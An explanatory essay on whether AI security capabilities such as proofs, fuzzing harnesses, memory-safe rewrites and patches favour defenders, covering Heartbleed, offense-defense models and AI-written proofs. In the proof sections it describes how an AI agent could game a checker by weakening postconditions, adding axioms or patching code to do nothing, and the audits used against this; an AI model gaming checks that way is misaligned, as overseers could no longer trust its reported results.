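# Which AI software capabilities favor defenders: proofs, fuzzing harnesses, memory-safe rewrites and patches

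## How software flaws become attacks, and where AI enters

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. Much of computer security depends on who finds a vulnerability first and what they do next. An attacker writes an exploit, while a defender writes a repair, or patch, and then has to get it onto every machine that runs the flawed program.

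AI systems can now do much of this work for attackers or defenders. They can find vulnerabilities, write exploits and patches, prove mathematically that code is free of certain flaws, build test programs that expose crashes, and translate old code into languages that prevent whole classes of flaws. How much each skill helps defenders depends on how flaws arise and how people remove them. One well-documented case shows most of these steps.

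### Heartbleed, from mistake to repair

OpenSSL is a free cryptography library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a new feature, the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the computer at the other end of a connection is still there. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back.

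OpenSSL's code read the stated length and copied that many bytes into the reply without checking that the message was really that long. An attacker could send a few bytes, state a length of about 64 kilobytes, and get back those few bytes plus whatever was next to them in the server's memory. They could repeat this as often as they liked. The Finnish security company Codenomicon reports on its question-and-answer page, *The Heartbleed Bug*, that it tried this on its own services and recovered secret encryption keys, passwords and emails, leaving nothing abnormal in the logs.

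The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's public code for two years before two teams found it independently, twelve days apart. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014), Neel Mehta of Google found it on March 21, 2014, while reviewing source code. Google patched its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on April 1. Codenomicon found the flaw on April 2 while extending a testing tool, which raised an alarm because the replies were suspiciously large for the requests.

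In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, the security researcher David Wheeler (2014) examined why the usual safeguards had not caught the flaw sooner. A second person had reviewed the code and also missed the problem. The main commercial analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, could not follow OpenSSL's tangled structure. Typical test suites mostly check that software answers valid messages correctly, not how it handles the invalid ones an attacker sends. OpenSSL also had just one full-time worker at the time.

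Heartbleed was a zero-day until OpenSSL published its fix on April 7. A zero-day is a vulnerability that somebody knows about while no fix is available, so defenders have had zero days to install one. It is still unclear whether any attacker knew of Heartbleed before then. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit it before the announcement. This is good evidence against widespread scanning, at least in the recorded months, but a few careful attacks on chosen targets could easily have escaped notice.

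The first exploit attempt in the recorded traffic came 21 and a half hours after the Heartbleed announcement, and by the end of April the researchers had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources. About two thirds of the attempts came from two public scanning services, so the total overstates the number of attacks. But someone did steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from Canada's tax agency over six hours, as the broadcaster VOA reported that month, and Wheeler describes a breach at an American hospital company that began with Heartbleed and affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

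The patch was a few lines of code that discarded any heartbeat whose stated length exceeded its actual length. Installing it took far more effort than writing it. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. All but five of the hundred most popular sites were safe within a day. Across the million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable two days after the announcement and 3.1% after eight weeks, with most of the progress in the first two weeks. A scan of the whole internet on April 24 found 588,686 vulnerable machines. More than half were embedded devices such as printers and firewalls, and administrators probably had no way to patch many of them.

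This delay between a fix becoming available and being installed is called the deployment lag. Ignorance of the flaw apparently explained only a small part of it. The researchers emailed half of the responsible network operators and waited nine days to email the rest. Just before the second batch of emails went out, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. But all 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed and acted on it. They usually explained that they had missed some machines or did not directly control them.

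An attacker who had copied a server's secret key could keep impersonating the server even after a prompt patch, so operators also needed to issue new keys and certificates (the files a site uses to prove its identity). Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same secret key, so their new certificates gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

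### Memory flaws and logic flaws

Heartbleed violated memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use at that moment. OpenSSL's developers wrote the library in C, a fast and widely used language that leaves this checking to the programmer, as its close relative C++ mostly does.

Some flaws make a program read or write in the wrong place in memory. Heartbleed read past the end of a message. Writing past the end of a block of memory, called a buffer overflow, is often worse because the attacker can change what the program does. Dan Wallach gave a toy example in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026), a talk he gave as a program manager at the US military research agency DARPA. A C program sets aside eight bytes for a password and keeps a variable nearby in memory that records whether the password was correct. An overlong password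 overwrites that variable, and the program lets the user in. Buffer overflows are an old problem, and the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) traces part of the 1988 Internet Worm, one of the first large network attacks, to one.

A program can also use memory at the wrong time. In a use-after-free, it frees a block of memory but later uses the old address, which may by then hold other data. An attacker who can influence that data can use it to affect what the program does.

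A program with a logic flaw can handle its memory correctly and still do the wrong thing. In early 2014 Apple fixed a bug, widely known as "goto fail", that made its devices accept certain invalid certificates, so an impostor could pass for a genuine website. Another common example is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Wheeler notes that this can happen in practically every programming language. Defenses that work by making memory access safe don't remove these flaws.

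How much such a defense could achieve therefore depends on the mix of flaws. An often-cited figure is that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws. It comes from a talk by Microsoft engineer Matt Miller in early 2019, and Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) repeated it that July. The figure covers vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue of known flaws, and the share stayed near 70% year after year. Chromium's *Memory safety*, a page by the project behind Google's Chrome browser, reports a similar share from a separate analysis of 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015. Half of the memory flaws in that analysis were use-after-free bugs.

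The 70% figure describes large codebases with a lot of C and C++, but people often apply it more broadly. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, for example, applies it to "all security vulnerabilities", which is too broad because a Python web application has few memory flaws of its own but can have many logic flaws. The share varies even among C and C++ products. Miller (2020) put it at about 66% for a version of Apple's iOS, 90% for Android and 60% for high-severity flaws in Chrome, ten points below Chromium's own count for the same browser. These counts also give a flaw that nobody ever exploited the same weight as Heartbleed. The 70% figure is therefore a decent guide to how many known flaws in such software would disappear if memory errors were eliminated, but a much poorer guide to how much harm that would prevent.

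### Proving, fuzzing, rewriting, patching

Defenders have several ways to deal with flaws like these, and four of them matter most for what follows.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Engineers often write the proof in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq that checks every step. A proof covers every possible input, which testing often can't do. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and Wheeler calculates that an ordinary processor would need over 10²² years to try them all. For Heartbleed, the specification could have been as simple as "this code never reads outside the memory it has allocated", and an engineer would have been unable to complete the proof because of the missing length check. The weak point is the specification, since a proof doesn't establish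 whether the program should do what it specifies. The National Academies give the example of a service that can be proved to meet its specification, which is to take a line of input and execute it.

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. It needs a harness, a small program that feeds those inputs into the code under test, and a way to detect failure. Fuzzing fell short on OpenSSL because reading too much memory usually doesn't crash a program. A compiler option called AddressSanitizer makes a program stop as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. In 2015 the security journalist Hanno Boeck combined it with a popular fuzzer and, as Wheeler recounts, found the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware. Fuzzing reveals only the flaws that its inputs trigger, so a clean run doesn't prove that none remain.

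**Rewriting.** Developers can move a program from C or C++ into a memory-safe language, one whose rules prevent memory-safety flaws. Rust is the usual choice where speed matters, though inside blocks marked "unsafe" the programmer is again responsible for memory safety. Wallach argues that converting every line of C and C++ to safe Rust would eliminate buffer overflows and use after free, and that memory safety would also have prevented Heartbleed. The hard part is knowing that the new program still does what the old one did. Developers can use equivalence testing, running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, but old codebases often lack a good set of tests to start from.

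A patch repairs a particular flaw and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so of the four capabilities it takes the least work to produce and is the easiest for a maintainer to accept. But as Heartbleed showed, somebody has to find the flaw first, the fix protects only the machines that receive it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look on the others.

### What AI changes

Almost every stage of Heartbleed's history depended on scarce expert attention. Hardly anyone was reading OpenSSL's code closely, and once somebody did, the fix took only a few simple lines. AI makes that kind of attention much easier to get, but a system that can read source code as Mehta did will find the same flaw for an attacker as for a maintainer.

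As an example of AI used for attack, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group probably used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On the defensive side, in Wallach's demonstration, Google's Gemini model translated his flawed password program into Rust. It removed the overflow and correctly handled the case in which the user supplies no password. The program was only a dozen lines of C, though, so translating it was much easier than translating OpenSSL would be.

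AI improves both attack and defense, so what matters is which capabilities help defenders more than they help attackers. Skills that sound defensive can help attackers too. Anyone can run a fuzzing harness to find crashes, and even a patch's value depends on how many people install it before attackers have studied it.

Differential development means deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives in time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) as differential technological development, with a focus on threats to human survival from technologies such as nanotechnology and machine intelligence. In software security, an AI lab would put extra effort into, say, proof writing or code translation, and try to get those skills working and in use before attackers get the full benefit of AI that finds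 and exploits flaws.

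## What makes a capability favor defenders

Security scholars use the term "offense-defense balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. The idea comes from the study of war between states, and it has several meanings when applied to computers. Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists some of them in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*: what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far a weak country can threaten a strong one, and the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. He collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, asks how AI would change each, and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

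A single capability is easier to judge than AI as a whole. Six questions help.

1. Must its user be able to change the code? Anyone with a copy of a program can search it for flaws, but only the people who run or maintain it can put a repaired version into service. An attacker gains little from rewriting a bank's software in Rust if the bank never runs the result.
2. Does it remove one flaw or a whole class? The patch for Heartbleed repaired Heartbleed. A move to safe Rust would also have removed the overflows that nobody had found yet.
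3. Does its output also inform attackers? They can learn from a crash report where a program breaks, and from a patch which lines were wrong. From a finished proof they mostly learn where not to bother looking.
4. How long until it protects anyone? Every patch is subject to deployment lag, and a rewrite needs a lot of testing before anyone dares to switch.
5. Who can afford it? *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) grants that some well-equipped companies may manage to verify all their software. Most companies, it argues, rely on old software and have too few security staff. They can still benefit when somebody else pays to improve a library they use.
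6. Where do attackers turn next? They may look for another kind of flaw, trick an employee, or pick an easier victim. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) cites a model by Bono in which one organization's defenses can send the attacker to another.

Many defensive skills also help attackers. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) use the term "equivalence class" for these skills, which include finding vulnerabilities and reconstructing a program's source code. They also include patch writing, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it may also be able to write an exploit. That argument applies to the model's skill. The patch itself helps defenders only once someone who controls the software accepts it.

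### A model of one program

Suppose a program has N exploitable flaws. Defenders fix a share p of them, and an attacker then has a chance q of finding any particular flaw that remains. There are N(1 − p) such flaws. The attacker misses each one with probability 1 − q, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

If a program has 100 flaws, defenders fix 80% of them, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each of the other 20, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding at least one. These numbers are invented, so only the comparisons below are meaningful.

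| Situation | Open flaws | Attacker's chance per flaw | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| Both sides improve: defenders fix 90%, attacker's chance doubles | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| Defenders remove 70 flaws as a class and fix 80% of the other 30 | 6 | 5% | 26% |
| The same, but attackers move all their effort to the other 30 | 6 | 17% | 67% |
| Starting case, plus 20 new flaws | 40 | 5% | 87% |
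| Starting case, but half the fixes are not yet installed | 60 | 5% | 95% |

If defenders halve the number of open flaws and the attacker becomes twice as likely to find each one, the attacker still finds one flaw on average, as before. A tool that finds flaws equally well for everyone could easily have this result.

Removing a whole class of flaws lowers the risk much more. Microsoft reported that memory-safety flaws made up roughly 70 in 100 of the flaws in its own products. Eliminating that share lowers the risk as much as fixing 94 of the 100 one at a time. If attackers improve and their chance per flaw doubles to 10%, the risk is 47% with the class removed, compared with 88% in the starting case.

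But the 26% depends on attackers dropping the effort they used to spend on memory flaws. If they redirect all of it to the remaining kinds of flaw and get the same return, the whole benefit disappears. That case is pessimistic, because someone who is good at finding overflows may be much worse at finding mistakes in a login procedure, and searches usually turn up less as they go on. A real program probably falls somewhere between the 26% and the 67%.

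### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, so the attacker is no more likely to find a flaw that defenders fixed than one they missed. If some flaws are easy for everyone to find, defenders will tend to fix the ones the attacker would have found, and the true risk is below 64%. The two nearly simultaneous discoveries of Heartbleed hint at such overlap, but they are only one case.

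The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so defenders' searches do little to deprive attackers of zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, report that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery supports his claim but doesn't settle it. They add that highly optimized tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, which would help defenders. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that because AI output is partly random, each side may find different flaws in the same code. A defender could then search harder than the attacker and still miss a flaw the attacker finds.

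Developers also keep adding flaws. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that defenders eventually stop every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, every open one has at least some fixed chance of turning up in each round of testing, repairs work, and later updates never undo them. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, but the mathematics is general. With 100 flaws and a 5% chance per round, their bound gives 95% confidence that defenders have stopped every attack after 153 rounds. If new attacks keep becoming possible without limit, defenders still eventually stop each one, but there may never be a moment when they have stopped them all. Class removal therefore has an advantage that the table leaves out, because a memory-safe language also blocks memory flaws that developers would have written in the future.

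*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue that defenders work through while attackers exploit those still open. In one example, AI makes flaws arrive four times as fast and speeds up attack and defense by the same factor. The typical number of open flaws stays the same, but successful attacks happen four times as often. When AI speeds up only the attackers' side, successful exploits rise disproportionately.

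Finding flaws faster also isn't enough if nobody has time to fix them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organizations with limited repair capacity, whose staff sort reports less well when overloaded, so a backlog leaves them exposed to attack. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes the reverse scenario, in which patching becomes fast enough but defenders find flaws too slowly to keep up with a growing number of attackers.

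The formula also assumes that every fix takes effect at once. In the table, deployment lag hurts defenders more than any other factor, and the 95% is still too low, because attackers can study the published fixes, which gives them a better than 5% chance of finding the flaws behind them. Lohn and Jackson (2022) used historical delays in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* About 80% of vulnerabilities had a patch by the time they became public, but after a hundred days only about half of all machines had patches for half of all vulnerabilities.

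If AI could write every exploit and every patch instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed at day 100 than without those technologies, according to CSET's summary of the modeling. Attackers gain more from the speed-up because patch writing was already fast.

A fix can also stop a known exploit without closing the hole. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI models in five nonpublic software environments, so that the models could not recall published answers. After a defender had stopped the first exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. The intervals were not independent, so this is not a failure rate for AI patches in general.

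### Can defenders run out of flaws to find?

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. In their model, the attacker searches hard enough to find A flaws and the defender hard enough to find D, out of N in total. Each side finds a random selection. The expected number of zero-days for the attacker is

A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With 100 flaws and both sides able to find 10, the attacker expects 9 zero-days. At 50 each the figure is 25, the maximum for equal effort. At 90 each it is back down to 9, and at 100 it is zero.

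Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so when both add effort, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Later the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and few are left for the attacker to use. They see the same pattern in land war. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts on its eastern border, did not cover the Belgian frontier, and Germany exploited that gap in 1940. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, so the defense might well have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

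The later part of this pattern depends on two conditions that software often doesn't meet. First, a flaw known to both sides must be useless to the attacker, which is true only once everyone has installed the fix. Heartbleed showed that this can take a long time. Second, defenders must find flaws faster than developers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves expect tools to favor defenders decisively if they find a large majority of flaws and outpace new ones, but call the short-term effect ambiguous.

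Whether a search for flaws eventually stops finding new ones depends partly on who or what is searching. Lohn and Jackson describe the rate of discovery after time t as a power law, proportional to t⁻ᵏ. If k is above 1, the total number of flaws the method will ever find is finite, and running it faster finds them all sooner. If k is below 1, the total has no limit under the formula. Earlier research put k between 2 and 4 for basic fuzzing, while for a large group of people working separately it was about 0.4.

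Lohn and Jackson recommended making discovery tools faster but not more creative, since a creative tool could keep finding flaws for attackers to use long after a program's release. A weakness of this advice is that the flaws are in the program whether or not defenders look for them. The advice is also out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, already reads code, forms hypotheses about where it might fail and tests them, much as a person would.

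*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities, too many to find and fix with current development methods. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* treats the number of flaws, and how easy they are to find, as one of the main unknowns. Much of the disagreement about AI is over this question. Better searching eventually helps defenders if the supply of flaws is small enough to use up. Otherwise, they need a way to shrink the supply itself, such as a proof or a memory-safe rewrite, because more bug hunting can't do that.

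### Why attackers may gain first

Guo and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, and their best argument is that mistakes hurt defenders more. An attacker whose AI-written exploit fails can try again, but a defender who installs a bad patch may break a working system, so somebody has to check it first. Attackers also need only one way in, and they can exploit the delay before defenders deploy a fix. Cheaper attacks make more targets worth attacking, while protection gets more expensive and poorer defenders may give up some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools holds back defenders in critical sectors but not attackers.

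Some of the evidence behind this forecast is now old. In early 2025, Guo and colleagues found that AI patch writing was mostly limited to research papers, and they found no work specifically on using AI to deploy patches. Tests by Heldt and colleagues in October 2026 gave less one-sided results, with models scoring higher on repair than on attack in two of the five environments and lower in three. But better repair scores would not remove the differences in risk and timing, which come more from the defender's situation than from the model.

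*Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report, argues that AI has helped defenders on balance so far, by letting them watch large networks and respond at machine speed, but that this could change in three ways. The first is cost. Older automated tools cost almost nothing to run, but the strongest AI models get better results the longer they run, and that computing costs money. A defender has to search all of its software, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. The report notes that the price of any given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year, which helps defenders who can wait but doesn't help much against an attacker who pays for the newest model today.

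This argument is strongest for software that only one organization uses. When millions of systems share a library, one thorough search for vulnerabilities can benefit all of them. Defenders can share discoveries and updates, which *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* counts as an advantage, while an attacker with a zero-day has good reason to keep it secret.

The second danger CNAS describes is AI that carries out whole attacks without people. Planning a sophisticated operation can take months and thousands of hours of work, which has limited what states can do with cyberattacks in a war. The third danger again concerns reliability, because attackers who don't mind collateral damage can use AI systems too unreliable for a hospital or a power company to risk.

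### Why defense may win in the end

People who expect defenders to end up with the advantage mostly accept that the transition could be bad. The forum post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that AI will make codebases much more secure in the long run, but that slow patching and old systems will leave people exposed for a while. Guo and colleagues also think the balance may shift toward defenders later. As AI finds and fixes more flaws and helps prove programs correct, the remaining ways to attack become harder to find and many attacks stop being worth the money. Defenders might also get new models first.

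Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, fear that AI could tip the balance completely toward attackers. They also sketch how defense might catch up, in stages they call speculative. First, AI would make vulnerability researchers more productive, and their tools would become products that ordinary companies can use. Developers would then build the search for vulnerabilities into their work, so that AI repairs flaws before release. Finally, organizations would patch the software they run without waiting for the vendor, which raises questions about who is liable when such a patch breaks something.

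Defenders have one structural advantage, control over the system under attack. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do by imposing delays and obstacles, provided that AI does this reliably and defenders keep up with new discoveries. It calls this outcome "far from guaranteed". According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says AI can be a net benefit for security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as their adversaries.

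Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving out Mythos Preview, offers a partial test. The model was much better at finding and exploiting flaws than any public one, and the first recipients were large American companies. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared them mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the comparison group, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

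That share fell because disclosures rose sharply while the number of exploited vulnerabilities stayed the same. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers exploit more vulnerabilities, at least in the first months, but they do not show that attackers achieved less. Mosk could also see only when vendors released fixes, not when users installed them.

Bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws in other companies' software, were indirectly affected. They had no access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with teams that did. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, while their reports on other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. Mosk found that they were no less likely to be active in a given month, so the other vendors got more outside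 help, which they will need if attackers also shift to their software.

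## How AI writes machine-checked proofs of software, and what has been proved

Proofs can rule out whole classes of flaws, but they used to be far too expensive for most software because experts had to write nearly every step by hand. AI agents now write most of those steps. In the autumn of 2026, they produced proofs about code that many people depend on, including the encryption library of the messaging app Signal.

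### From a program to a theorem

This small C function reads one byte from an array. It takes the array's address `a`, its length `n` and a position `i`.

```c
uint8_t read_at(const uint8_t *a, size_t n, size_t i) {
    if (i < n)
        return a[i];
    return 0;
}
```

Before anyone can prove the function safe, somebody has to state what "safe" means. A specification usually has a precondition, which the function may assume, and a postcondition, which it must guarantee. Here the precondition is that the program may read the n bytes starting at address a. The postcondition is that the function never reads outside them. As a theorem, for all a, n and i:

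if the bytes from a to a + n − 1 are readable, then every array address x that the function reads satisfies a ≤ x < a + n.

The proof has two cases. If i < n, the function reads only the address a + i, which is at least a and less than a + n. If i ≥ n, it reads nothing from the array. These cases cover every position, so the theorem holds for every array and position.

If the programmer had typed `i <= n` instead, the function would read address a + n when i equals n, and the prover would have to show that a + n < a + n. That is false, so no proof exists. The programmer can also find the input that triggers the flaw by looking at where the proof attempt gets stuck.

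A proof also needs a model, a mathematical description of what the code does when it runs. On a 64-bit machine, for example, addresses wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a + i could come out smaller than a. A model of the real machine includes this wraparound, so the proof has to use the fact that the whole array fits below the limit.

Engineers can model a program's design, its source code or its compiled machine code. Category Labs started with a design, the rules by which the Monad blockchain checks that accounts keep enough in reserve to pay their fees. The team found a bug within a few weeks, before anyone had started implementing the rules. But a proof about a design doesn't cover the finished program, so the team later had to prove separately that the C++ function matched the model.

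Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, give a similar warning about AI-written models in *The proof is in the spec*. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude describe one of the company's software kits in Lean, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct.

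A proof about source code does not cover whatever the code runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. A proof about the complete machine code would have had to account for the runtime too, and it would remove the need to trust the compiler. Such a proof is much longer, though, because one line of C can become many instructions.

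### How agents find a proof

An AI agent reads the theorem and the code, writes a proof, runs the checker, reads the error messages and tries again. By late 2025 this worked well on individual functions. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 849 tasks from eight Rust projects, including operating systems, a memory allocator and a storage system. Experts had already verified these projects with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust code. For each task, *VeruSAGE* removed the proof of one function and had an agent write a new one.

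One of the simpler functions takes an address width w between 32 and 52 bits and computes 2ʷ − 1. The proof has to show that the subtraction never goes below zero and that the result stays under 2⁵². The human author still had to give Verus two hints. The average task was much harder, with 947 lines of code, more than half of them specification.

The best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of the tasks, averaging 7.2 minutes per task. In earlier research, an older model, GPT-4o, had a success rate of 20% or less on three such projects. Yang and colleagues also built an elaborate system that taught models about verification. It helped a weaker model, but Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 did better with an ordinary coding agent, a short prompt and access to Verus.

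Memorized answers probably don't explain these results. The agents completed 83% of 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system that had not yet been released, and proved 33 tasks that the human experts had not finished. But each task came with a complete specification and the statements of helper theorems that people had already chosen, so the agents were completing proofs that people had partly planned.

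*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from the verification company Galois, describes the same limitation. Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps, but it needed an expert as "project manager". *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, August 2026) still describes a similar division of work. Agents wrote the proofs for parts of a widely used compression library, with 1,595 sessions on one function, while people kept control of the models and specifications. The work exposed a case of undefined behavior involving empty input, where the C language puts no limits on what the program may do.

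Agents have to share the work of proving something about a large program. A proof about a function needs only the preconditions and postconditions of the functions it calls, so different agents can work on different functions at the same time. Anthropic divided the work in a similar way when Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At first the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a platform that recorded every theorem statement and which other theorems it depended on, so each agent could see what to prove next and reuse finished results. Dozens of agents then wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

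### Why a wrong proof does little harm

Language models make mistakes, sometimes in arguments that look convincing. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this hardly matters for proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. In a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel does the final check. Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, demonstrates this with a faulty proof that 3 is odd, which Lean immediately rejects even though the statement is true.

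A failed proof attempt therefore wastes computing time but does little other harm. Mistakes usually hurt defenders more than attackers, as Guo and colleagues argued, but with proofs defenders, like attackers, can tolerate many failures.

This argument requires a sound kernel, meaning one that accepts only valid proofs. Like any program, a kernel can have bugs, so programmers have written several independent kernels for Lean, and Lean (2026) describes a public site where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might have gone unnoticed with a single kernel.

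The agent must also prove the right theorem. An agent told to make the checker accept its work could weaken the postcondition, change the program, or add an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that makes the proof easy. *AXLE* (2026), which presents a set of tools for Lean, explains that a file can compile without proving the intended statement. Its stricter checker compares the result with a separate file containing the theorem and allows only three standard axioms. This checker can still accept a false proof if someone uses Lean's more advanced features to insert unchecked statements, so the paper points to stronger tools for that case.

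Yang and colleagues took similar precautions. Their prompt forbade agents from changing the code or the conditions, or assuming anything without proof, and a separate program checked for violations.

### Proofs from fuzzing harnesses

Proving properties of existing software normally requires someone to write a specification for each program first. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers, working with the verification company Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They avoided writing the specifications themselves by taking them from fuzzing harnesses that the libraries' developers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

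In the method described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler combines a library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. The compiler adds AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors, and a similar tool for undefined behavior, so that either kind of error makes the program crash. Software then generates a theorem from the compiled program and Theorem's mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

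Roughly, the theorem is that the program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed check, for every input under 64 MB.

Some harnesses also test whether the library gives the right answer. A harness for a compression library might compress some data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails rules out some logic flaws as well. de Moura gives an example of this kind of theorem from a separate project, in which an AI translated zlib into Lean and then proved that, for any data under a gigabyte and any compression level,

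decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

When Claude found a real bug in a library, it wrote a patch, and the software generated a new theorem for the repaired program. Claude could have cheated by patching the program to do nothing, since it would then never crash. To discourage this, the researchers penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change.

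The project covered 239 entry points, the places where a harness passes its input to the code, and it took a few weeks according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). People don't have to read the proofs, but they do have to trust the theorem and its harness, the models of the processor and of Linux, and Rocq together with the computer it runs on.

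Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which, Anthropic says, had gone unnoticed for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Finding these bugs may have been as useful as the proofs, at least in the short term, because Google's fuzzing program had already tested the libraries.

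OpenNET describes two further proofs that cover more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote a new interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were all known edge cases.

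### What the harness proofs leave out

The proofs apply to RISC-V programs that run as a single thread, with a fixed memory budget and all their libraries built in. They don't cover flaws caused by interference between threads, or faulty hardware. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them separately when a program starts. A proof about the RISC-V version is still strong evidence, though not proof, about the same source code on a laptop, because most memory flaws come from the source.

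Claude could not prove some targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those targets, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. The cost of generating proofs is another obstacle, and Lim and colleagues list using fewer tokens (the units of text a model produces) as one of the next steps.

Their main criticism is that a fuzzing harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order.

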